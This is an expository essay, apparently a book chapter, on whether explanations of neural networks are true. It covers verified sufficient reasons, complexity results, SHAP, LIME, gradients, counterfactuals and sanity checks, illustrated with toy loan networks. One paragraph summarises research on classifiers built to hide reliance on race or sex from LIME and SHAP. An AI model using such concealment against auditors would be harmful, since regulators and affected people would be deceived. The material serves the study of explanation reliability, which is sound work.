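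People have blamed the difficulty of following neural networks on their size, their use of continuous numbers, their nonlinear units, their hidden units that stand for nothing anyone chose, and the way training adjusts their weights a few examples at a time. One can test each of these by adding it to a model that people can already follow. Network A has nonlinear units and hidden units, and it would accept fractions as inputs, but anyone can trace it in a minute. Size makes more difference. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions in which each answer determines the next, but nobody could survey a tree with a million questions.

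Step-by-step training makes it hard to explain why a network's weights have the values they do. Even a model with two weights may have gone through thousands of small adjustments, each depending on the ones before, and nobody can retrace them if nobody recorded the order of the examples. The finished network's computation is no harder to trace, however, since the same weights typed in by hand would produce the same behaviour.

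A large network can still have a short, true explanation. A network with a million weights that all equal 1 just adds up its inputs, and that sentence describes it completely. The obstacle to such an explanation is a large number of weights with no short description of what they do together.

### Truth against graspability

Räz thinks that an explanation must be both grounded in fact and graspable, and that these requirements conflict. His example is a single output of a network. We could cite its whole history, including the model, the training process, the data and how people produced each of them. All of this would be true, but nobody could take it in. We can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the question, but Räz expects that even the relevant facts will often be too many. The explainer then usually has to distort some of them, which makes the explanation easier to grasp but less true.

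According to Räz, the scientific community must be able to grasp a scientific explanation, but each individual listener need not. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato looks for a firmer standard based on complexity that no human can reduce, whatever their language or skills, and argues that deep networks have a great deal of it.

A true explanation need not be complete, so even if Räz is right that there are too many relevant facts, it doesn't follow that we have to distort any. "Tomas has no steady income" omits his other two answers and every weight in the network, but it is true and enough to guarantee his refusal. A large network could be explained the same way if a few facts about each input guaranteed the output. Whether they do is a mathematical question, and some researchers try to answer it with proofs.

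### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for an output is a set of input features whose values guarantee that output whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. The applicant who answered yes to all three of the bank's questions has the input (1,1,1). For each set of her answers, the table shows another applicant, if there is one, who shares those answers but whom the bank refuses.

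| Answers held fixed | Refused applicant who shares them | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | no |
| a | (1,0,0) | no |
| b | (0,1,0) | no |
| c | (0,0,1) | no |
| b, c | (0,1,1) | no |
| a, b | none | yes, minimal |
| a, c | none | yes, minimal |
| a, b, c | none | yes, not minimal |

So she has two minimal sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {a, c}. A steady income guarantees approval when combined with either a home or a guarantor. Networks A and B compute the same function, so these results hold for both.

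Minimal reasons for the same output can differ in size. An applicant who answers no to everything has two, the lack of an income and the lack of both a home and a guarantor. Neither includes an unnecessary feature, but only the first is a minimum reason, meaning one with the fewest features possible. Sufficient reasons therefore work for this applicant, unlike the test of changing one factor at a time.

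### How a program proves one

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva showed in 2019 how to find minimal reasons for neural networks' outputs with automated solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical or numerical constraints can all hold at once. *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes the method as starting with all the features and removing them one by one. At each step, the solver looks for an input that agrees with the original on the remaining features but gets a different output. The feature stays out if the solver proves that there is no such input, and otherwise goes back in.

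For input (1,1,1), we might begin by removing a. The solver finds (0,1,1), which the bank refuses, so we put a back. We then remove b, and the solver proves that the bank refuses nobody with an income and a guarantor, so b stays out. When we try removing c, the solver finds (1,0,0), which the bank refuses, so we put c back. The result is {a, c}. If we had tried c before b, we would have got {a, b}.

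The solver cannot test every input to a large network, so it works with ranges of values. Suppose we want to prove that {a, b} is sufficient in network B when c can be any number from 0 to 1. If a and b are both 1, then g1 is 1, and g2 and g3 both equal c. A crude method records only that g2 and g3 are each between 0 and 1. It can therefore show only that y = 1 + g2 − g3 is between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a refusal. A better method also records that g2 and g3 are equal, and so proves that y is always 1.

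When such bounds are not enough, the program can split the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU's total is positive and one where it is negative. With sixty undecided units, it might have to check up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion.

VeriX, a tool that Wu and colleagues published in 2023, uses a neural network verifier to apply the remove-and-check procedure to images. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for the loan networks because it holds only if the pixels outside the reason change by no more than a small amount ε. Its successor, VeriX+, saves time by testing groups of pixels at once.

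### The largest networks so far

De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that earlier methods could find provably minimal reasons for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They also tried a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights and biases. For images of handwritten digits, the reasons contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours each to find. For small colour photographs, the reasons contained an average of 731 of the 1,024 pixels and took about seven hours each. These averages cover only three images of each type.

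The program stopped any query that took longer than a minute and kept the pixel in the explanation. It never found an input showing that a pixel was needed. We therefore know that the 452 pixels are enough, but perhaps most of them could be removed. De Palma and Urban also tried sorting the pixels into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those it could not decide, and those for which it found a change in the output. This was about three times faster on the digits and put 207 pixels in the last group. But the changes that flipped the output could also alter the undecided pixels, so they do not prove that each of the 207 was necessary.

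Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, used faster, rougher bounds on a small ResNet-type network, on which methods that require exact minimality ran out of time or memory. With these bounds they proved an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels irrelevant in about half an hour, leaving a reason of about 548 pixels. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that the necessary verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and that verifiers often work within numerical tolerances, so even the proofs may need qualification.

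A list of 548 pixel values is shorter than the full image, but no one could hold it in mind. Displaying the pixels as a picture may sometimes help, but De Palma and Urban found the 452-pixel kind too coarse to be informative. So far, the explanations proved true for medium-sized networks have not been short.

### How hard the problem is

Faster computers may help, but there are also theoretical limits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about three types of model with yes/no inputs. One type, the perceptron, is a single weighted sum with a cutoff. A question counts as fast to answer if it can be answered in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

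| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

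A yes/no problem is in NP if someone can quickly check a proposed proof of a yes, and in coNP if someone can quickly check a proposed proof of a no. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no fast method answers any of the four questions for all networks with hidden layers. Finding a small reason is harder still because it combines two searches, one for a set of features and one through every way of filling in the other features, to check that the output stays the same. This is harder than any problem in NP only if NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which is also unproved.

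Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change to the input that flips the output is harder for deeper networks, for example those with 36 layers rather than 6. This result holds for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, assuming that the levels of W(Maj), a hierarchy of computational problems, are all distinct.

These results concern how hard it is to find reasons in the worst case. Every output still has a minimum sufficient reason, and for the loan networks we found them with a small table. The results also do not match people's sense of which models are easy to understand, since small reasons are hard to find even for decision trees, which people usually consider transparent. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

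Networks are hard because their features interact. In a perceptron, the most that each feature can lower the score doesn't depend on the others, so we can leave out features starting with those that can lower it least. The perceptron that approves anyone for whom 2a + b + c is at least 3 follows the bank's rule exactly. (No weighted sum could do so without the cutoff.) The applicant with three yeses scores 4, one point more than she needs. Letting b or c vary could lower her score by one point, and letting a vary could lower it by two. So we can leave out b or c, but not both, and never a.

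Neural additive models keep this advantage by giving each feature its own small network and adding up the results. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that finding minimum reasons becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if each small network can combine even a fixed number of features. No polynomial number of calls to a verifier is then enough in the worst case, unless several complexity levels that theorists believe to be distinct are the same. Refaeli and colleagues recover efficient methods when the interactions are sparse, or when the reasons must meet a stricter guarantee than sufficiency. A bank could therefore make true reasons easier to find by choosing an additive model with sparse interactions or none, but this doesn't help with a network that already exists.

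### What guarantees an output and what explains it

A proved sufficient reason looks much like one of Hempel's explanations. The network's function acts as the law, the fixed features are the particular conditions, and the output follows from them. Hempel's account has a classic problem with irrelevant facts, since it allows John Jones's birth control pills to explain why he didn't become pregnant. A minimal sufficient reason avoids this problem because it cannot contain a feature that never affects the output.

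But suppose the bank tells the applicant with three yeses that it approved her because she has an income and a home. These two facts guarantee approval, but the bank would still have approved her without the home, because she has a guarantor. It could equally have cited the guarantor instead of the home, and nothing in either network favours one reason over the other. Which one she hears depends on the order in which a program tested her answers. The order of testing matters for real networks too. On a small traffic sign classifier, De Palma and Urban found that reasons averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s.

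The bank could avoid the problem by giving her both reasons. Together they imply that she needed an income and at least one of the other two, which fully describes how the approval depended on her answers. But there can be a huge number of reasons. If a bank asks twenty questions and approves anyone who answers yes to at least ten, an applicant who answers yes to all twenty has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing ten of the questions.

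People often also want to know how a decision could be reversed. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) distinguishes abductive explanations, which identify features sufficient for a decision, from contrastive ones, which identify what would have to change to reverse it. Vera's only minimal sufficient reason is that she has neither a home nor a guarantor. This might suggest that she needs both to reverse the decision, when either would be enough.

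With images, the meaning of a reason also depends on ε. If no change of up to ε to the pixels would alter the output, then the empty set is a sufficient reason, though it would be absurd to conclude that nothing in the picture led the network to call it a seven. Boumazouza and colleagues present such explanations as showing why a prediction is or is not robust to small changes, which seems the right way to read them. If we drop the limit, a reason must guarantee the output for every possible setting of the other pixels, so it may include many pixels only to rule out images that no camera would ever take.

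A sufficient reason therefore gives a true account of what was enough for the output. It only partly explains why the output occurred, and someone who takes it for the full explanation will often be misled. It also leaves out the steps between the reason and the output, which differ in networks A and B even though their reasons are the same.

### Explanations as compressions

The bank with twenty questions has a one-sentence rule, "approve anyone with at least ten yeses", but this sentence is not among the 184,756 reasons. To state the rule briefly, we need the idea of counting. So an output may have a short true explanation that no one can write as a list of input features.

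More generally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that we understand a set of observations when we have a shorter account from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They add that an explanation has to be a compression that helps someone understand. A zip file doesn't qualify because, although shorter than the original document, it is no easier to understand.

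This definition keeps Räz's two requirements, that the account reproduce what the network does and that people be able to use it. It does not specify which short descriptions people can use, and Räz doubts that any formal criterion of simplicity would. But it lets us ask when a short description must exist.

Most functions have no true explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Ten yes/no questions distinguish 1,024 kinds of applicant, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for approving or refusing them. Any language chosen in advance has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description that short. The rest need at least 1,000 bits, and a table of all the answers takes only 1,024. Neural networks can compute even the rules without short descriptions, since Barceló and colleagues prove that networks can simulate any logical circuit.

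Banks do not train networks on patternless rules, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network that does well on new examples must have learned some regularities in its training data, whereas one trained on randomly assigned answers can only memorise those answers. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think that explaining networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless unless the principle is true.

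The conjecture may be true, but good performance on new examples doesn't establish it. A network is already a compression, because a few million weights determine its response to more images than anyone could list. Describing the regularities it has learned could take a page or a thousand books. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite cases of researchers finding genuine algorithms inside networks, but they accept that networks may also memorise some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

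A single network can also have short explanations for some decisions and only long ones for others. For example, a network might take applicants' answers to three hundred questions and apply a simple rule to everyone except one applicant, whom it refuses because of an accident of training. It would approve anyone who differed from her in only one answer. Most applicants could get a short, true explanation, but hers would have to include all three hundred answers, because any sufficient reason that left one out would also apply to someone the network would approve.

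## Do feature attributions and surrogate models say true things about a network?

Reasons that come with a proof are still too slow to find, or too long to read, for most networks in use, so people who have to explain an output mostly rely on quicker methods. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. Other methods imitate the network with a simpler model, called a surrogate, or look for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them after training.

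The loan networks are small enough that we can work out each method's output and compare it with the facts. Our example is the applicant who answered yes to all three questions, so her input is (1,1,1) and the bank approves her.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient. If f is the function the network computes, feature i's score is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as input i changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Near (1,1,1), a small rise in a raises network A's output by the same amount, so a scores 1. A small rise in b raises h1 and h2 equally, and the output unit subtracts one from the other, so b scores 0, and c also scores 0. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

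A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an input, but a yes/no answer can't change by a tiny amount. Vera, for example, has an income but neither a home nor a guarantor. Her answers bring the total in A's output unit to exactly 0, where the ReLU bends and has no definite slope. Most software uses a slope of 0 at that point, so all three of her scores are 0. A bank would be wrong to conclude from these scores that owning a home would have made no difference to her.

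Integrated gradients is a method that looks further afield. It averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, which is supposed to represent the absence of information, to the actual input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt

If the baseline is an applicant with three noes, the line runs through the points (t,t,t) as t goes from 0 to 1. A's output stays at 0 until t reaches 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the slope is 1 for all three inputs. After 1/2, h2 cancels any further effect of b and c, so only a still has a slope of 1. So a scores 2/3, and b and c score 1/6 each. Network B has different slopes along this line, but they average to the same scores.

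### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let n be the number of features. Feature i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

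where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the average change in the output when feature i arrives, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

We can again start from an applicant who answers no to all three questions and switch to the real applicant's answers one at a time. The output changes from 0 to 1 once she has an income and one of the other two. Switching the income answer changes the output in four of the six possible orders. Switching the home or guarantor answer changes it only when that answer is switched second, right after the income. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor.

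Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the base value. A missing feature scores 0. If the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. But the theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing.

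Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the usual ways of handling missing features, which are to replace them with those of a fixed baseline or to average the output over a reference population. If the baseline is Vera, the applicant's scores become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, since Vera also has an income. If we average over all eight kinds of applicant, the scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12.

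Another option is to average only over people who share the features already known. This can give credit to features that the network ignores. Suppose a network looks only at whether applicants have an income, half of them do, and exactly those people also have a phone contract. Learning that someone has a phone contract then tells us as much about the output as learning that she has an income, and each feature scores 1/4. The contract's score correctly reflects how much the contract tells us about the output, but it would be false to say that the network relied on it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, but some of their approximations assume that features are independent, which turns the calculation into an average over the whole population. Users who don't know which version their software computes can't tell what its scores mean.

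### Surrogate models

LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a surrogate to the network's behaviour near one input. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of a picture. It then makes many copies with some of the parts removed and runs the network on each. Finally it fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, by minimising

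Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here z ranges over the altered copies, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The possible copies of (1,1,1) are the eight inputs in our table. If we use each of them once, weight them equally and leave out the penalty, the best fit is

g = −0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c.

If approval requires a score above 0.5, this surrogate matches all eight of network A's decisions, so its fidelity is perfect. Yet it computes a different function. Both give our applicant a score of 1, but the surrogate gives Vera 0.5 and network A gives her 0. In the surrogate, a home adds 0.25 to anyone's score, whereas in A it doesn't change the score of people without an income.

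In the surrogate, an income counts three times as much as a home, but that ratio is a property of the surrogate we happened to fit. The rule "approve if 2a + b + c is at least 3" also gets every one of the bank's decisions right, and there an income counts only twice as much.

The ratio also depends on how much weight distant copies get. If each removed feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 0.96, 0.16 and 0.16, so an income counts six times as much as a home. This surrogate fits better near our applicant but gives Vera about 0.70, so it would approve her at the same cutoff. Lundberg and Lee found another weighting that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

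Surrogates can still help people discover facts about a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program (not a neural network) that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on posts held back for testing, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Researchers can test whether the program relied on such words by deleting them from a post and running it again.

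### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes an input x′, as close as possible to x, for which f gives a different decision. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, treats these explanations as the main alternative to feature scores. For our applicant, removing only the home or only the guarantor doesn't change the decision. The bank would refuse her if she had no income, or if she had neither a home nor a guarantor. If we measure closeness by the number of changed answers, the closest counterfactual is the one in which she has no income.

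We can easily check claims of this sort by running the network on the altered input. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is harder.

Sullivan mentions the criticism that different counterfactuals for the same decision can contradict each other. Vera's two counterfactuals, one about a home and one about a guarantor, are both true. They conflict only if the bank presents each one as the only remedy. A true counterfactual may also be poor advice. If Vera had to give up her job to move to a town where she could afford a home, she would lose the income that the counterfactual holds fixed.

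### Different scores for the same decision

The table collects the scores for the applicant with three yeses. They are the same for networks A and B.

| Quantity | a (income) | b (home) | c (guarantor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output if this answer alone becomes no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline of three noes | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value, baseline of Vera | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
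| Shapley value, average over all eight applicants | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Surrogate, all inputs weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surrogate, close inputs weighted more | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Every number here is correct, but "her income mattered most" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the comparison. Her income mattered most if we ask why the bank approved her when it would refuse someone with nothing, but not at all if we ask why it approved her and refused Vera. The home's score also depends on how we measure it. It is 0 when we change the home alone, and 1/6 when we count how often the home changes the decision as her answers are added in different orders.

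Faithfulness in Oh and Jin's sense depends only on the model, so the simplest way an attribution can be false is by giving a wrong number. Software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of cases, and the estimate may be off. An attribution can also be false because the explainer names the wrong baseline. The bank would do this if it gave our applicant the scores 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and told her the baseline was someone who had nothing.

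Most often, people probably draw a wrong conclusion from a correct attribution score. A loan officer who sees 1/6 next to "home" might wrongly tell the applicant that she would have been refused without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim as one of four ways in which research on neural networks goes wrong.

Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the choice depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. They recommend that researchers publish their baseline and other assumptions with their scores. They seem right about bare scores, but whether a bank would have refused an applicant if she had no home has a definite answer that doesn't depend on which properties one prefers.

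### Must these explanations be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complicated to comprehend, "must be wrong". An explanation, as she uses the term, is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the black box, and we could use it instead. So an explanation of a genuine black box must differ from it, and is inaccurate wherever it does.

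But a surrogate can make the same decisions as a model without working the same way, as the linear surrogate of network A does. Rudin could reply that A was never a black box, since a simple formula could have replaced it. She is probably right that no simple surrogate gives the same output as a really complicated network for every input.

A surrogate that differs from the network on some inputs is false if someone presents it as a description of what the network does with every input. But many post-hoc explanations are much narrower. "The bank would have refused her if she had lacked an income and everything else had stayed the same" is true of network A without imitating it. It omits what happens to other applicants, but that doesn't make it false. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that complete faithfulness often requires a complete description of the model, so they asked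 only for fidelity near the input.

An explanation with a limited scope can mislead people who don't know its limits. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where it fails, but someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where the surrogate stops being reliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers rarely try to find out.

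Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so we cannot trust any of them. This isn't quite right either, because for any given applicant we can compare the two outputs and discard the surrogate's explanation if they differ. The harder cases are those where the two models give the same output for different reasons.

Rudin's best example of this comes from the models that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict a model's outputs fairly well from race, and so give the false explanation that the model predicts someone's arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary model. It fitted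 a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which may not be true.

This objection doesn't assume that an incomplete explanation is false. A surrogate could match the model's predictions for every real defendant and still be wrong about what the model used, so high fidelity does not establish faithfulness. Someone with access to the model could find out whether it uses race by checking whether race is among its inputs and, if it is, changing only race to see whether the prediction changes.

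Rudin also shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Both may accurately show which pixels affected the scores, but they don't show how the network used those pixels, so they can't explain why it classified the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, claims that LIME and SHAP explanations have "no formal relationship" to the model. This is wrong about SHAP with a stated baseline, since the score of 2/3 follows from network A's outputs by a formula. The claim is more plausible about the model's internal steps, because A and B get the same scores despite working differently. Sullivan replies to Rudin that falsehood is not in itself a fault, since scientists use deliberate distortions all the time, but true statements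 about a network don't need that defence.

### Correct scores that mislead

Even exact scores with a clear baseline can mislead people. Suppose the bank also starts lending to people with a guarantor but no income or home, perhaps students whose parents will pay. Otherwise its rule stays the same. Our applicant with three yeses still gets her loan, but her Shapley values against a baseline of three noes are now 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

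The home scores 0 because two effects cancel. If the answers arrive in the order income, home, guarantor, the home raises the output from 0 to 1. In the order guarantor, home, income, it lowers the output from 1 to 0, because the bank's new exception excludes homeowners. In the other four orders it changes nothing. (Averaging over all eight kinds of applicant also gives the home 0.)

An income and a home together still guarantee approval, and neither is enough alone, so the home belongs to a minimal sufficient reason for the decision. Yet its score is 0, which most people would take to mean that the home was irrelevant. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have constructed yes/no functions with this defect, and others in which a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient reason scores above or below 0. They conclude that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter.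 The scores are still correct averages, since the home's effects do cancel out, but it is false that the home had nothing to do with the approval.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024. It covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For sufficiently rich classes of models, using these scores to predict how the model would respond to a change in a feature can be no better than guessing.

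To see how this is possible, suppose a network takes only a person's income as input and outputs 0 for someone who earns nothing and 1 for Vera. A complete method has to give her income a score of 1, whatever the network outputs for any other income. The score is the same whether the output is rising or falling at Vera's income, so she can't use it to work out whether a small pay rise would help her.

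Sarpong and Commey take Bilodeau's theorems to mean that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable. The theorems rule out some of the most common reasons for wanting an attribution score, but they don't imply that any score is false.

### Networks with scrambled weights

Saliency maps became popular partly because they looked convincing. The best-known early test of them is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that shows what a network has learned should change when its weights do. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Since these labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the maps should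 again have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which computes its map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave maps that hardly changed however many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After much of the network had been randomized, the pattern of positive and negative scores was gone, but a person could still make out the bird in the map.

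*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the test images. When the images were composed so that only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

Similar problems affect other techniques for studying networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper reports a similar artefact in a version of BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's internal activity correlated with whether the reviews were favourable. The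 paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and reporting only results that exceed those from the copy.

These tests can reveal false claims about what a network has learned, but they don't show that every score from a random network is false. A random network has a gradient too, and software can compute it correctly.

Researchers have also checked attributions against models whose decisive feature they knew. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race or sex alone but were designed to hide this from both methods. On three datasets, LIME ranked an innocuous feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases. SHAP did so in 84% to 100% of cases when the classifier used one such feature as a decoy, and less often when it used two. Both methods rely on a model's responses to artificial inputs,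 and a model can respond differently to real cases. A regulator who had only these explanations would have believed something false about how the model treated real people.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

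Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets of court records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. They measured how often two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. For a network trained on news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top features the same rank. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). But the pixel scores from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001.

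The study suggests that more complex models may lead methods to "differently false explanations", but some of its results suggest that the methods disagree because they measure different things. On the court records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this from the formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while the other two also account for how large each input is or how far it lies from a baseline. The pairs would differ even if every calculation were perfect, as the rows of our table do.

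All but one of the data scientists said that the numerical scores from different methods were not directly comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree about which features mattered most. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners cited an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide. If the two explanations concern different questions, it makes sense to decide which question one is asking, but hardly any of these practitioners seem to have done that.

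Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations are true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a network for agreement between methods as well as accuracy. The methods then agree more often because the network has changed, which gives us no independent reason to think that what they agree on is true.

### Criteria for robust explanations

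Philosophers of science often trust a result more if several methods with different weaknesses all lead to it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this idea into two criteria for explanations of networks. They call the first explanatory robustness. Different methods with the same goal should give similar explanations of the same output, and dissimilar explanations of very different ones. If X(z) and Y(z) are two methods' explanations of an input-output pair z, d measures the distance between explanations, and φ translates one format into the other, the requirement of agreement is

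d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε,

where ε is a tolerance that depends on the context.

Several methods might still agree by luck or share a mistake. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to be robust on its own before it is compared with others. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. They allow some exceptions, since the same explanation may sometimes be right for two different cases. Guided backpropagation failed this standard when its maps stayed the same for trained and random networks. The maps for the husky and the flute fail it too. Many of Krishna's comparisons would not count, because the criteria apply only to methods with the same goal.

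Schuster and Boge accept that an explanation can meet both criteria and still be false. They think consistency is generally our only way to make explanations more trustworthy, because we lack a "ground truth" to compare them with.

The loan networks suggest some caution about the criteria. Our applicant and someone with an income and a home but no guarantor differ in one answer, and the bank approves both. Measured against three noes, the home's Shapley value is 1/6 for our applicant and 1/2 for the other. Both values are correct, but a strict requirement that similar applicants get similar scores would reject one of them. Networks A and B are different models with identical scores, and this is also correct, because they make the same decision about every applicant. Schuster and Boge can accommodate this if they compare models by their outputs, as they mostly propose, but not if they compare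 them by internal structure.

The lack of a ground truth is also less general than they suggest. Nobody has an independent standard for the "importance" of a pixel, but anyone who can run the network can test a claim such as "the output would change if we blacked out this region" by blacking out the region and comparing the outputs.

Passing the test with random weights may guarantee little, as a large medical study illustrates. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks of different designs on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, on about 304,000 decisions per network. Grad-CAM passed the test with random weights on both networks. But on one network LIME agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM and SHAP, and on the second Grad-CAM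 agreed only weakly with LIME and SHAP.

Chapagai and colleagues found that checking whether a map focused on the right part of the picture barely helped to detect the networks' mistakes, even though between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. They measured how far each map concentrated on the chest and added this to a warning system based on the network's own confidence. The system's ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones never rose by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, maps that concentrated more on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital and with fewer in Hanoi.

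These results don't show that the maps were false. A network can base its diagnosis on the right part of an X-ray and still get the diagnosis wrong, and an accurate map of that decision would look reassuring. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for one common network design, the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, is an exact rearrangement of the score the network gave to the diagnosis. This guarantees that the map is true of the network, but it also means that the map provides no independent evidence that the diagnosis is right.

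## Can a false model give real understanding of a network?

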